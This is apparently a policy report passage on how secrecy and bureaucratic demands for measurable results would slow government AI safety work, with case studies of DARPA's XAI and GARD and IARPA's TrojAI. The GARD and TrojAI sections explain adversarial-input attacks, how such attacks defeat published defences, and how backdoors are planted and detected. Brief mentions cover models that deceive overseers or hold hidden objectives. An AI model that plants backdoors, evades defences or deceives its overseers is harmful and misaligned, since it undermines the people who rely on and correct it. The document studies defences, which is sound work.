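Frontier companies already keep most of their training methods secret, but they publish a fair amount of safety research and let some outsiders test their models. Government secrecy would therefore change safety work more than capability work. This seems a stronger reason than anything in the nationality data to expect friction to affect the two unequally, although nobody has measured how much safety work gains from being open.

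### Oak Ridge

In his 1975 talk *Los Alamos from Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman described how secrecy affected safety in the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. The plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was enriching uranium for the bomb. Most of its workers did not know what they were handling, and the army did not want them to find out.

Emilio Segrè, a physicist from Los Alamos, visited the plant and saw workers moving containers of uranium solution. They planned to handle the enriched uranium the same way. The army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and assumed smaller amounts were safe. It didn't know that water slows neutrons and makes them much more effective, so a far smaller amount in solution can start a chain reaction. The reaction wouldn't have exploded like a bomb, but its radiation could have killed the people nearby.

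Los Alamos worked out how much material the Oak Ridge plant could safely keep in one place, and Feynman went there to explain. Rules alone would not have been enough, because staff who didn't understand the danger couldn't recognise it in situations the rules didn't cover. On Robert Oppenheimer's advice, Feynman told the officers that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the plant's staff knew how the process worked. A colonel thought about it for a few minutes and agreed. The engineers then redesigned parts of the plant.

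Feynman's talk also contains an example from capability work. A group of young soldiers at Los Alamos ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers were for, and they finished three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to tell them, they invented better methods and finished nine problems in three months. Secrecy probably doesn't explain all of this ninefold speedup, since the group was also gaining experience, and Feynman was telling the story thirty years later. Still, the example is a reason not to assume that secrecy leaves capability research unhindered.

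### Leningrad and Chernobyl

In November 1975, part of the core of a reactor at the Leningrad nuclear power station overheated, destroying a fuel channel. The reactor was an RBMK, the same Soviet design as the one that exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986. INSAG-7, a 1992 report by the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, concluded that the Leningrad accident had already revealed major weaknesses in the design and its operation. The staff at Chernobyl did not know the nature and causes of that accident because the organisations that ran the two stations had not exchanged the information.

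More openness between the stations might not have been enough. INSAG-7 also describes tests in 1983 at the Ignalina station in Lithuania, which showed that inserting the control rods could briefly raise the reactor's power instead of lowering it. In this case the designers did tell the other stations, but they didn't make the design changes they promised, and the stations didn't adopt the precautions the designers recommended. The same flaw contributed to the explosion at Chernobyl.

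These cases support the fairly narrow claim that if one team in a secret AI project discovers that a model behaves dangerously under certain conditions, compartments may keep this from another team that is about to create those conditions. Requiring every incident report to go to everyone who runs similar models would remove much of this risk but weaken secrecy somewhat.

We can't estimate from these cases how much secrecy slows safety research. At Oak Ridge, someone already knew the answer and only needed permission to share it, whereas in AI safety often nobody knows the answer, and secrecy means fewer people look for it. Nuclear history may also exaggerate the danger, because people write far more about the secrets that led to accidents and near misses than about those that didn't. And AI staff can usually talk to the model they are working on, which gives them a better chance of noticing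 trouble than a worker who didn't know what was in the green liquid he was moving.

### When secrecy helps safety work

Some evaluations require classified knowledge. To judge whether a chatbot's answer would help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to recognize a correct answer, and most people with that knowledge work for governments. In 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, whose experts tested Anthropic's models in a classified environment.

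The agency later gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that was controlled but not classified. The company used it to build a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. In August 2025 Anthropic reported 96 percent accuracy in preliminary tests. Not all of its engineers needed clearance, because people who already had it did the secret work and produced a list the others could use. But outsiders can't check whether the list is complete.

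That arrangement could serve as a model for a government project, at least for nuclear, chemical and biological dangers, where governments hold secrets relevant to the test. It would help alignment research less because, as far as outsiders know, no agency holds classified knowledge about how to stop a model from deceiving its overseers.

Yudkowsky suggested a different benefit in his 2013 discussion of economic growth. He worried that safety researchers who share their ideas freely may also help others build unsafe AI. Researchers who share this worry have to keep some results to themselves, so other groups waste time repeating the work. In a trusted secret project, thousands of researchers could share ideas without leaking them, as government cryptographers do. He thought this would let more safety work happen in parallel, though it might not reduce the number of steps that must be done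 in sequence. He would consider trusting a government with such a project only if it had clearly shown that it understood the problem, and he usually regarded this as politically impossible.

In the safety-margin model, equal friction in a project that shut outsiders out completely reduced the total from 48 units to 40. Sharing would have to make the project's researchers a fifth faster to make up the difference. That doesn't seem impossible if the project brings together safety teams from several companies that now hide their work from each other. But the project would have to keep few secrets internally while keeping its work secret from the world, and the need-to-know rule limits internal sharing.

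## Management hierarchies and the preference for measurable research

After clearance rules determine who may work on a model, managers decide what those people work on. In a government project, many of these managers would be several levels away from the research and would have to defend their spending to auditors and Congress. That would give them a reason to prefer research with countable results, which could leave some kinds of safety work without enough support even if the paperwork moved quickly.

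### Scientific forestry

Scott, in *Seeing Like a State*, explains legibility through the scientific forestry of late eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony. Officials there wanted to know how much timber a forest would yield, because timber brought in revenue. This was hard to estimate in an old forest, where trees of many species and ages grew in no particular order. According to Alexander's *Book Review* (2017), planners cleared the old forests and planted evenly spaced Norway spruce, the species that produced timber fastest. An official in the capital could then estimate a forest's yield without having seen it.

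The first planting of spruce grew very well. The second produced 20 to 30 percent less timber, according to *Seeing Like a State Means Missing What Matters*, a set of notes on the book. Clearing the old forest had destroyed the fungi, insects, animals and plants that kept it healthy. The early timber figures were accurate, but they left out what later timber depended on. Because spruce takes decades to grow, the officials who planted the first trees could report success and retire long before anyone saw the damage.

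Officials need some simplification to do their jobs. In *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), Scott compares local names for people and places with the names that states give them. Local names are precise enough for residents, but an official "stranger" needs names that work across many localities at once. A manager with forty research projects is in much the same position. An alignment researcher can tell a colleague that a model behaves oddly when it thinks a deadline is close, and the colleague will know what she means, but the manager needs something he can compare across all forty projects.

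### How an agency comes to prefer measurable work

A manager might have $20 million a year for safety research. He has to show his superiors that the money was well spent, and they have to show Congress. Since he can't judge every project himself, he asks each team for milestones, such as a report every six months and a target for the end of the year.

A team that tests models for hacking ability can promise 200 tests on three models by June. But a researcher who suspects that current training methods will fail in a way nobody has described yet can't promise much, because she doesn't know what she will find. It is easiest for her to leave that idea out and propose something she is sure to finish. The manager then never sees the idea, so work of that kind can go undone without him ever turning it down.

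*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) describes a scientist who ignored this pressure. In 1980 Mario Capecchi applied to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, with three projects. The reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work. They unanimously opposed the third, a plan to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it had almost no chance of working. NIH gave him the grant but strongly recommended that he drop the third project. He put almost all his effort into it anyway, expecting to lose his funding if he had no good data in time. Four years later, the reviewers of his renewal wrote that they were glad he hadn't followed their advice, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

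NIH did pay for the research, because the grant let Capecchi move money between projects. A stricter agency would have held him to the plan. But people retell this story because the gamble succeeded, so it is weak evidence of how often reviewers are wrong when they call a project hopeless.

The safety-margin model in this report counts all safety work in the same units, so it can miss this kind of harm. Suppose the project's 10 units a year consist of 4 units of evaluation, 3 of interpretability and 3 of exploratory alignment research, which doesn't yet have a settled method or goal. If managers move 2 units a year from exploratory alignment research to evaluation, the total after four years is still 40, so the slowdown factor for safety work as a whole is 1. But the factor for exploratory alignment research is 3, and the project ends with 4 units of it instead of 12. The move is a disaster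 if people need at least 10 units of that research to survive the dangerous level, but an improvement if they were short of evaluation.

### Ranking AI research by legibility

No study appears to have ranked AI research by how easily a manager can measure it, so the order in this table is a judgement.

| Work, from most to least legible | What a manager can count | What the count can miss |
|---|---|---|
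| Capability work | Benchmark scores, computing power used | Whether the model is as good at real tasks |
| Evaluation | Tests run, models covered, reports delivered on time | Dangers that nobody thought to test for |
| Interpretability | Papers, scores on a few newer benchmarks | Whether an explanation of the model is true |
| Exploratory alignment research | Papers, staff | Whether the idea would work on a more capable model |

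Recent research supports this order only roughly. Evaluations are easy to count, but the counts can be misleading. A manager who counted completed tests would probably have been satisfied with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, although both companies' evaluations had missed serious problems. OpenAI later built new evaluations from its model's failures, and nobody could have made those a milestone a year earlier. Running known tests is therefore very easy to measure, while inventing new ones is closer to exploratory research.

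Interpretability has more measures than it used to. SAEBench, a set of tests that Adam Karvonen and colleagues published in 2025, evaluates sparse autoencoders, which are tools for splitting a model's internal activity into simpler parts that people can try to label. Karvonen and colleagues scored more than 200 of them on eight measures and found that improvements on the measures researchers usually relied on did not reliably make the tools more useful in practice. An agency that had paid for progress on the usual measures could have received it without getting more useful tools.

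Researchers can also make obscure work easier for outsiders to understand by testing it on a problem with a known answer. In 2025 Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams, who didn't know what it was, to investigate. Three teams found it, which is a result even a distant official can understand. The result may not carry over to objectives that a model picks up by accident, because nobody has the answer to check against.

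Some alignment work is easy to count. Anthropic, for example, could count the flawed training environments its staff repaired in 2026. A theory of how people could supervise systems much smarter than themselves has no comparable figure. An agency could therefore spend heavily on what it calls alignment research but fund only the countable part. The ranking seems right on average, but each kind of work includes some research that managers can follow and some that they can't.

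### How reviewers treat novel proposals

Agencies often ask experts to judge proposals that managers can't judge themselves. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues tested how well this works in a real grant competition at an American medical school (*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, 2016). They randomly assigned 15 of 150 proposals to each of 142 researchers, who scored them out of 10 without knowing who wrote them.

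The measure of novelty was the share of possible pairs among a proposal's standard keywords that had never appeared together in the medical literature. The most novel proposal scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel one, after adjustment for topic, format and the applicant's publication record. Proposals in the most novel fifth accounted for most of this difference. Among the least novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score. *Evaluating Novelty* (2017), a study of panels that select research and development projects, similarly argues that organisations prefer projects of intermediate novelty.

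The medical school result is weaker than it looks. Boudreau and colleagues couldn't assign novelty at random, and they had enough information on the applicants for only 689 of the 2,130 scores. Without the adjustments, the gap shrinks to 0.25 points, which could easily be due to chance. They think the adjusted figure is more accurate but accept that very novel proposals may simply be worse on average.

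In the same experiment, reviewers whose own research was far from the proposal gave it about one point more than reviewers who worked on nearly the same thing. Reviewers were assigned at random, so this is good evidence that distance caused the higher scores. This goes against the simplest version of the legibility argument, in which distance makes people harsher. Experts probably notice more faults, so a panel of alignment researchers might be tougher on an alignment proposal than a panel of general computer scientists. But the distant reviewers in this experiment were medical researchers who could follow the proposals reasonably well, and none had to defend a budget to Congress.

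Agencies can add to the problem by averaging reviewers' scores. If three reviewers give a routine proposal 7, 7 and 7, and an unusual one 10, 9 and 1, the routine proposal wins by 7 to 6.7, although two of the three reviewers preferred the other. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) point out in *Choose Your Moments* that agencies typically use a simple average, and that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings.

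### Novel work takes longer to show results

An agency might correct its mistakes by giving more money to those of its researchers who have been successful. This works badly if important research looks unimpressive at first.

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, tracked citations to about 1.06 million articles published in 2001. They called an article novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier article had combined, and gave more weight to journals from distant fields. Only 11 percent of the articles were novel. They classed the top 1 percent in each field as highly novel.

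Over 14 years, highly novel articles had 40 percent higher odds of being among the most cited 1 percent in their field and year. That raises a 1 percent chance to about 1.4 percent. Their citation counts also varied more than those of ordinary articles. They were less likely than ordinary articles to be among the most cited during the first three years, but more likely from the fourth year onwards. Moderately novel articles had an advantage only after at least nine years.

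Highly novel articles also appeared in journals whose impact factors (a measure of how often researchers cite a journal) were 18 percent lower. Novel work was more likely to become highly cited in other fields, but not necessarily in its own. An official who asked the leading people in a field which recent work mattered most could therefore get a misleading answer.

Wang and colleagues counted only published articles, so research that failed completely isn't in their data. Their definition of novelty is also crude, because an original alignment paper might cite the same few conferences as other papers. AI researchers cite new work much faster than most scientists did in 2001, so the delay in AI may be shorter than three years. But even a two-year delay would matter in the worked example, where AI reaches the dangerous level after four years, because a manager who reviews projects every year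 would make most of his decisions before the delay was over.

### Evidence that expert review works

Reviewers' scores partly predict later success. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes an analysis of 130,000 NIH grants, in which a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 percent fewer citations, 14 percent fewer follow-up patents and 19 percent fewer high-impact publications. The difference was largest for high-impact publications, which would be unexpected if reviewers recognised only safe, modest work.

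Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the same data for only the 102,740 grants ranked in the top 20 percent, because NIH now seldom funds anything below that range. Within it, the scores explained about 1 percent of the variation in citations. If NIH had used the scores to fund only half of these grants, a grant from the more cited half would have had a 58 percent chance of being chosen, compared with 50 percent in a lottery. Only grants in the top 2 percent clearly did better than the rest. Even among grants with the best possible score, 17 percent never produced a cited paper.

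Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, doubt that data on funded grants can show whether review scores predict how well research turns out. Both worked at the NIH centre that runs the reviews. They found that the few grants NIH funds despite worse scores aren't typical of applications with similar scores. NIH also negotiates changes after the review, so the research it funds may differ from the proposal reviewers scored. Citations are a limited test too, because an idea that reviewers reject may never produce a paper to cite.

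Most likely, reviewers can separate sound proposals from bad ones but can't rank the sound ones very precisely. The harm this does depends on the budget. An agency that can fund every sound safety proposal loses little by relying on reviewers, but if it can fund only a tenth of them, small biases against novelty or obscure methods could decide most of the grants.

### The bias in private laboratories

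Private laboratories also prefer some kinds of research to others. Scott argues that large companies, like state bureaucracies, simplify the world in order to manage it. A company can measure its revenue as easily as the foresters measured their timber. Companies will probably neglect problems they can leave unsolved and still sell their products, as Christiano's advice implies.

Product pressure can ease for a while, as it did when Anthropic moved product engineers to security work in 2026. How companies reward their managers may also matter. Azoulay and colleagues cite a study by Lerner and Wulf in which companies that gave the heads of their research laboratories more long-term pay produced more heavily cited patents, while short-term incentives made no visible difference.

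A government takeover would probably replace a preference for commercially useful research with a preference for measurable research. Product managers have mixed feelings about evaluations because they can delay a release, whereas officials ask for test reports early and often. Interpretability is commercially useful when it helps engineers find out why a model is misbehaving, so it might lose some support if the product teams disappeared. Exploratory alignment research doesn't help sell a model or produce results for a quarterly report. It may already be short of money before a takeover, in which case it would have less funding to lose under a government hierarchy.

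A state also has an advantage over a company here, because it can pay for research that no customer wants. Governments and foundations have tried several ways of funding such research without demanding results that researchers can't promise.

### Long grants to people

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American foundation, funds selected scientists for five years at a time and usually renews the award at least once. Its scientists can change direction whenever they like. If HHMI ends an award, it keeps paying for two more years while the scientist looks for other funding. A typical NIH grant of the period lasted three to five years and paid for a defined project.

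Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and relied mainly on NIH funding. They excluded scientists who had no good match in the other group, which left 69 and 348. They gave more weight to the NIH scientists whose records were most like those of the HHMI group, and compared how each group's output changed after the appointments.

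HHMI support raised the number of papers scientists published by an estimated 39 percent and the number in the most cited 1 percent by 96 percent. The HHMI scientists also had more failures, publishing 35 percent more papers that did worse than the least successful paper of their earlier careers. They changed topics more often as well, so they seem to have taken more risks, as the foundation wanted. NIH reviewers gave their grant applications worse scores than the comparison group's.

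HHMI didn't choose its scientists at random, and it may have been good at picking people who were about to take risks anyway. It also gave them a lot of money, and they published no more papers per dollar than scientists with NIH grants. Azoulay and colleagues don't know how far the programme could expand, because it accepts only scientists of exceptional promise.

Timing is a bigger problem for AI. The two groups performed about equally well for about three years after the appointments, and the HHMI scientists pulled ahead only after four or five years. If AI becomes dangerous in four years, long grants that start today might produce their best results too late. Long grants look much better to someone who expects to have ten years. A government that expects to need them would have to start them well before it takes over a laboratory.

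### Open calls for proposals

An agency can also let applicants choose the problem. The US Air Force, which gives research grants to small companies, used to specify exactly what it wanted, such as a replacement for the silver paint on aircraft. In 2018 it added open competitions, where a company could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need. It kept running the specified competitions and used the same review process for both.

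*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) studied 2,283 companies that applied for such a grant between 2017 and 2019 and had never won one before. Reviewers scored every application, and the budget determined how many could win. Companies just above the cutoff are much like companies just below it, so later differences between them probably come from the grant.

| Outcome by early 2023 | Effect of winning an open competition |
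|---|---|
| A later defence contract outside the grant programme | +11.4 percentage points |
| Venture capital investment | +12 percentage points |
| A patent | +8.9 percentage points |
| A patent that drew on an unusually wide range of fields | +7 percentage points |

Winning a specified competition had no positive effect on any of these outcomes. It did make a company more likely to win further grants from the same programme, which the Air Force regards as a failure because the grants are supposed to lead to something it can use. The open grants did better even though they were smaller, at about $50,000 for three months compared with $150,000 for nine.

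Open competitions attracted younger companies, but this doesn't explain the whole difference. Among companies that had applied to specified competitions before, winning an open one still had positive effects. Within specified competitions, vaguer topics led to more patenting than very precise ones. Congress was convinced enough that in 2022 it required every part of the Defense Department with such a programme to hold at least one open competition a year.

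Alignment research might gain less from open competitions. Howell and colleagues think the Air Force's worked partly because companies could offer the military something they were already developing for private customers. An alignment researcher with an early theory usually has no such customers. An open call for AI proposals could attract mostly capability work unless the agency restricted it to safety, as the UK's AI Security Institute does with its alignment grants. The Air Force programme also includes no classified projects. A secret AI laboratory could hold an open competition among its own cleared staff, but it would miss the newcomers who made the Air Force competitions more varied.

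### Lotteries and managers with discretion

Fang and colleagues would let reviewers identify the best 20 percent of proposals and then choose among them at random or according to the agency's priorities. New Zealand's Health Research Council already uses a lottery for its Explorer Grants. A lottery would remove small biases among good proposals and save reviewers' time, but it can't help an idea that reviewers reject in the first round or one that its author never submits. Fang and colleagues base their case on how little reviewers' scores predict and give no results from the New Zealand scheme.

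An agency can also appoint programme managers who know the subject and let them choose projects. DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, is the best-known example. Such a manager could fund the proposal that scored 10, 9 and 1, talk to the researcher every month and judge her progress without a fixed milestone. He has less need for measurable results because he is closer to the research. But this approach depends heavily on one person's judgement, and it only works if the people above him accept that judgement. If auditors later demand a measurable reason for every grant, he has to ask his researchers for the same milestones as everyone else.

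## What DARPA's Explainable AI and GARD programmes show

DARPA's managers have had this freedom in several programmes on understanding AI systems and protecting them from attack. The results give some idea of how much progress a fast government agency can make on safety in four or five years, and how useful the work remains when AI changes during that time.

### How DARPA runs a programme

DARPA hires a programme manager for a limited term, usually three to five years. The manager chooses a problem, gets the agency to fund it and publishes a call for proposals. Several teams from universities and companies win awards and try different solutions. They work in phases, with tests along the way, and know from the start when the programme will end.

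DARPA's funding process avoids some ordinary bureaucratic friction. The programme manager doesn't have to specify exactly what to buy, because each team proposes its own method. DARPA can also choose the type of agreement. The call for proposals for Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) allows contracts, grants, cooperative agreements and "other transactions", which are exempt from most federal purchasing rules.

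The research still starts slowly. Research for Explainable AI began nine months after the call for proposals. For AIQ, a more recent programme, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Researchers ask industry for ways to guarantee the performance and accuracy* (2024) reported the call in June 2024. SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025) lists an award to the research institute SRI in May 2025, eleven months later. Teams need some of this time to write their proposals.

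A nine-month wait slows a four-year programme by a factor of only about 1.19, but, as with purchasing, it would matter far more for an urgent test of a model about to be released.

### Explainable AI

DARPA began planning Explainable AI (XAI) in 2015 and spent a year surveying researchers. It published the call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, on 10 August 2016. Research started in May 2017 and ended in 2021. David Gunning, who created the programme, left halfway through, and Matt Turek took over.

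The Explainable AI programme was for people who use AI systems at work. For example, an intelligence analyst whose software flags suspicious videos needs to know why it flagged one before she reports it. An officer who sends out a drone needs to know when it is likely to make a mistake. The programme's work overlaps with interpretability, but it aimed to help users make decisions, and a correct account of what happens inside the model was only one way to do that.

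Eleven teams built systems that could explain themselves. A twelfth, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the results. DARPA doesn't seem to have published a total budget. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a presentation for applicants, Gunning (2016) expected each team to cost $800,000 to $2 million a year. At those rates, eleven teams would cost between $35 million and $88 million over four years. According to Daigle (2017), in *Team investigates artificial intelligence, machine learning in DARPA project*, one team's four-year contract was worth close to $8 million, which is near the top of Gunning's range for a single team.

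Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe three approaches:

- Deep explanation changes a neural network so that it learns features people can understand, or trains a second network to explain the first one's decisions.
- Interpretable models have a structure that people can follow, such as a list of rules or a diagram of causes.
- Model induction leaves the original model alone. Researchers vary its inputs, watch its outputs and build a simpler model that behaves in roughly the same way.

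Some of this work resembles current interpretability research. The team led by Charles River Analytics, for example, looked inside a network for concepts that people would recognise. It then added and removed those concepts to see how each affected the network's decisions.

### Testing explanations on people

In the planned user tests, some people would perform a task with a system that explained all, some or none of its decisions. Others would use a good conventional system that couldn't explain its decisions. Comparing full explanations with none would show whether the explanations helped. Comparing the team's system with the conventional one would show whether the team had given up accuracy to make its system explainable.

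The evaluators measured whether users liked the explanations, did the task better, could predict what the system would do next, and trusted it when they should.

About 12,700 people took part in the Explainable AI programme's studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiments, and the rest worked alone, many of them online. A local ethics board had to review each study, and then a Defense Department office reviewed both the study and the board's decision. These reviews protect participants, but they add friction that a team improving an image classifier's accuracy rarely faces.

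DARPA hasn't said how long the human-subjects reviews took. Any delay would affect research on how people understand or supervise AI much more than research on a model's internal activity, because the latter doesn't need human subjects.

### What the programme found

In 2021 the managers and the lead evaluator concluded that no single kind of explanation works for everyone. A doctor explains a diagnosis differently to a colleague, a patient and a review board, and an AI system would have to adjust its explanations similarly.

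The teams in DARPA's Explainable AI programme started from the common assumption that explainable systems are less accurate. They found some evidence against this, because training a system to explain itself can give it extra information to learn from. If that happens often, some interpretability work also advances capability.

The user studies had mixed results. One study compared four combinations of explanations, and none was clearly best. In another experiment, people who followed a structured review procedure were better at finding flaws in an AI system's reasoning than people who didn't. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found that a system that could also take users' advice increased their trust more than explanations alone did, though greater trust is an improvement only if the system is reliable enough to justify it.

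The original plan was for the psychology team to build a computer model that would predict which explanations help people. The team couldn't do this, so it produced descriptive models instead. DARPA also dropped its plan to test every team on common problems, because exploring a wider variety of problems seemed more valuable. This made the teams harder to compare. In the final year, evaluators scored the quality of each user study, including its task, participants and analysis.

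With these changes, DARPA accepted a less convenient way of measuring progress because the original one didn't suit the research. This is evidence against the worry that government agencies will always hold researchers to their original milestones. A programme with twelve teams and one manager could probably make such changes more easily than a government AI project with thousands of staff.

### Saliency maps and the trained model

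Several XAI techniques used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to the model's decision. If a classifier labels a photograph as a dog, the map might highlight the ears.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether these maps depend on the model. One check replaced the model's weights with random numbers, which destroys what the model has learned. A map that explains what the model learned should then change substantially, but some methods produced much the same map. Adebayo and colleagues compare these methods to edge detection, which finds the outlines in an image without a trained model.

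*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods fully passed. In one example, a network trained on randomly labelled digits could do no better than guess, yet many of the methods still produced a sensible-looking map for a handwritten zero.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes other researchers who argue that the result of the 2018 test depends on the images. They combined images so that the parts relevant to the decision were in different places, and some methods that had failed the original test passed the new one. The 2018 result therefore doesn't show that every method that failed is useless, though it is a good reason to distrust a map that merely looks right.

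Asking users whether they like an explanation can't show whether it depends on the model. A map that highlights a dog's ears may seem clear and helpful even if a model with random weights would produce the same map. XAI's prediction tests were better for this, because a map that doesn't depend on the model shouldn't help anyone predict the model's mistakes.

Researchers at Google Brain and Berkeley published this result in October 2018, when XAI was 17 months old and holding its first formal evaluations. They could test the methods because they were public. If XAI had been classified, outsiders might have found the same flaw in public methods without knowing that a government team relied on them.

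### GARD and altered inputs

GARD, short for Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, dealt with inputs altered to mislead a model. In its announcement, DARPA (2019) gives the example of a stop sign with small visual changes. A person still sees a stop sign, but a self-driving car's software classifies it as a 45 mph speed limit sign.

Suppose x is an image, y is its correct label, and L(x, y) measures how wrong the model is. An attacker looks for a change δ that makes the error as large as possible, while changing no pixel value by more than a small amount ε:

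maximise L(x + δ, y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

The simplest attack calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the error, then moves every value by ε in that direction. A small colour image may contain 150,000 values. If each change shifts the model's score by 0.0001, together they shift it by 15, which may be enough to change the answer even though the picture can look the same to a person.

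Defences at the time worked against specific, predefined attacks. GARD aimed to develop a theory of what makes models vulnerable, defences against broad classes of attack, and more realistic tests. Hava Siegelmann managed the programme at first, and Bruce Draper later took over. In April 2020, 14 months after DARPA announced the programme, Intel and Georgia Tech announced that they would lead one of the teams in a planned four-year effort.

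The best-documented result is Armory, a test platform. According to DARPA (2021), researchers can use it to test a defence against known attacks, then change the scenario and repeat the test. It relies on an open software library that began outside the programme. ExecutiveGov (2021) reports that GARD also used a public set of images of physical patches that can mislead a model, and quotes GARD's manager as wanting researchers to learn "how their ideas really work".

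### Why stronger tests overturned published defences

A defence is robust on an image if no change within the allowed limit can fool the model. Researchers usually can't check every possible change, so they run an attack and count how often it succeeds. If a standard attack fools the model on 100 images out of 1,000, the defence is at most 90 percent robust. Someone may later find an attack that fools the model on 700 of the same images, which would show that the defence is at most 30 percent robust.

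Many published defences failed in this way because their inventors had tested them only against attacks designed for undefended models. Some defences round off pixel values or add random noise so that an attacker can no longer calculate which changes to an image increase the model's error. The dangerous inputs still exist, and an attacker who knows about the defence can search for them by replacing the rounding with a smooth approximation or averaging out the noise over many attempts. Other defences add a second model that rejects suspicious images, but an attacker can look for changes that fool both models at once.

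A defence that has resisted every known attack may still fail against a new one. Better testing can therefore reduce measured safety progress, even though researchers understand the problem better. A manager who judged GARD by its defences' scores might have mistaken good testing for failure.

It isn't clear how well GARD's own defences held up, and DARPA doesn't appear to have published a final comparison of them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* reports that in early 2022 Draper described techniques for defending already-trained models as "brand new". DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that by March 2024 DARPA had passed technology from the programme to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, but this doesn't prove that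 the technology works against a determined attacker.

### TrojAI

IARPA, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, ran a similar programme called TrojAI. It dealt with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model. For example, the attacker might train a classifier to recognise traffic signs correctly unless a sign carries a certain yellow sticker. The model passes ordinary tests because the testers don't know about the sticker.

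*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the programme in unusual detail. IARPA presented it to possible applicants in February 2019, published the call in May 2019 and started work in 2020. Teams received collections of clean and tampered models and had to tell them apart. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a public leaderboard that outside researchers could also enter, but fewer took part than the organisers had hoped.

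The teams found two main ways to detect a backdoor. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models, but in large ones the traces of a backdoor are too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion works backwards from a model's behaviour to the input that causes it. With a traffic-sign classifier, a tester can take each possible wrong label and search for a small pattern that makes the model choose it. This takes more computing power, but it was arguably the most successful method in the competitions.

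Language models make this search much harder. If a model has a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces and the trigger is five pieces long, there are more than 10²² possible triggers. A trigger can also be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation, which no list of words would capture. Reese and colleagues conclude that language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible".

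They also consider the complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem. The teams could reduce the threat, but nobody could be certain that a repaired model was clean. The programme also found that models sometimes develop similar weaknesses by accident, such as associating cows with grass because most training pictures show cows in fields. More encouragingly, some of the programme's methods can help find and fix these weaknesses too.

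### The programmes and the models of the day

The table sets the three programmes beside AI systems from the same years.

| Date | Safety programmes | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | DARPA publishes the XAI call | AlphaGo, image classifiers |
| May 2017 | XAI research begins | Google researchers introduce the transformer, the design behind modern language models, that year |
| October 2018 | First XAI evaluations; Adebayo and colleagues publish their test | Google releases BERT, an early transformer model |
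| February 2019 | DARPA announces GARD; IARPA presents TrojAI | OpenAI announces GPT-2 |
| June 2020 | Early TrojAI round on image classifiers | OpenAI releases GPT-3 |
| 2021 | XAI ends; GARD's test tools become public | GPT-3 |
| November 2022 to March 2023 | GARD and TrojAI continue | ChatGPT, Meta's LLaMA, GPT-4 |
| March and April 2024 | GARD technology goes to a Pentagon office; TrojAI runs a language-model round | GPT-4, Claude, Gemini |
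| October 2024 | TrojAI round on repairing language models | OpenAI's o1 reasoning model |
| January 2026 | TrojAI final report | Reasoning models and AI agents |

DARPA and IARPA presented their programmes in the same month that OpenAI announced GPT-2, so both plans came from a time when AI security work mostly concerned image classifiers. By the time GARD's technology reached the Pentagon office, GPT-4 had been out for a year. XAI had a similar problem earlier. In TechTalks' *Inside DARPA's effort to create explainable artificial intelligence* (2019), Gunning said deep learning had become "the only game in town" since the programme began. By then, teams that had chosen other kinds of model in 2016 were working on approaches that fewer people used.

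When AI changes this quickly, even a moderate delay can waste much of a project's value. Suppose a defence stays useful for six years after researchers choose the problem, and the research takes four. People can then use the defence for two years. A nine-month wait for contracts cuts that to 15 months, a loss of more than a third, even though the slowdown factor is only 1.19. If the defence stays useful for only four and a half years, the same wait means it is out of date before it is finished.

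Lack of access to model weights, as well as friction, can delay safety work. TrojAI's April 2024 language-model round came 46 months after GPT-3. For the first 32 of those months, researchers mostly lacked a powerful language model whose weights they could examine. OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private, and TrojAI's work on language models became possible only after Meta released LLaMA in February 2023. A government project would own its models' weights, so its safety researchers could avoid this wait if clearance rules let them see the weights.

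### What was still usable at the end

The tests and data stayed useful for longer than the methods they were used to evaluate. XAI produced a public software toolkit and a good deal of knowledge about designing user studies. That knowledge doesn't depend much on the type of model, so a study of whether a chatbot's explanations mislead people can use the same experimental conditions. The saliency maps became less useful, at least those that barely depended on the model.

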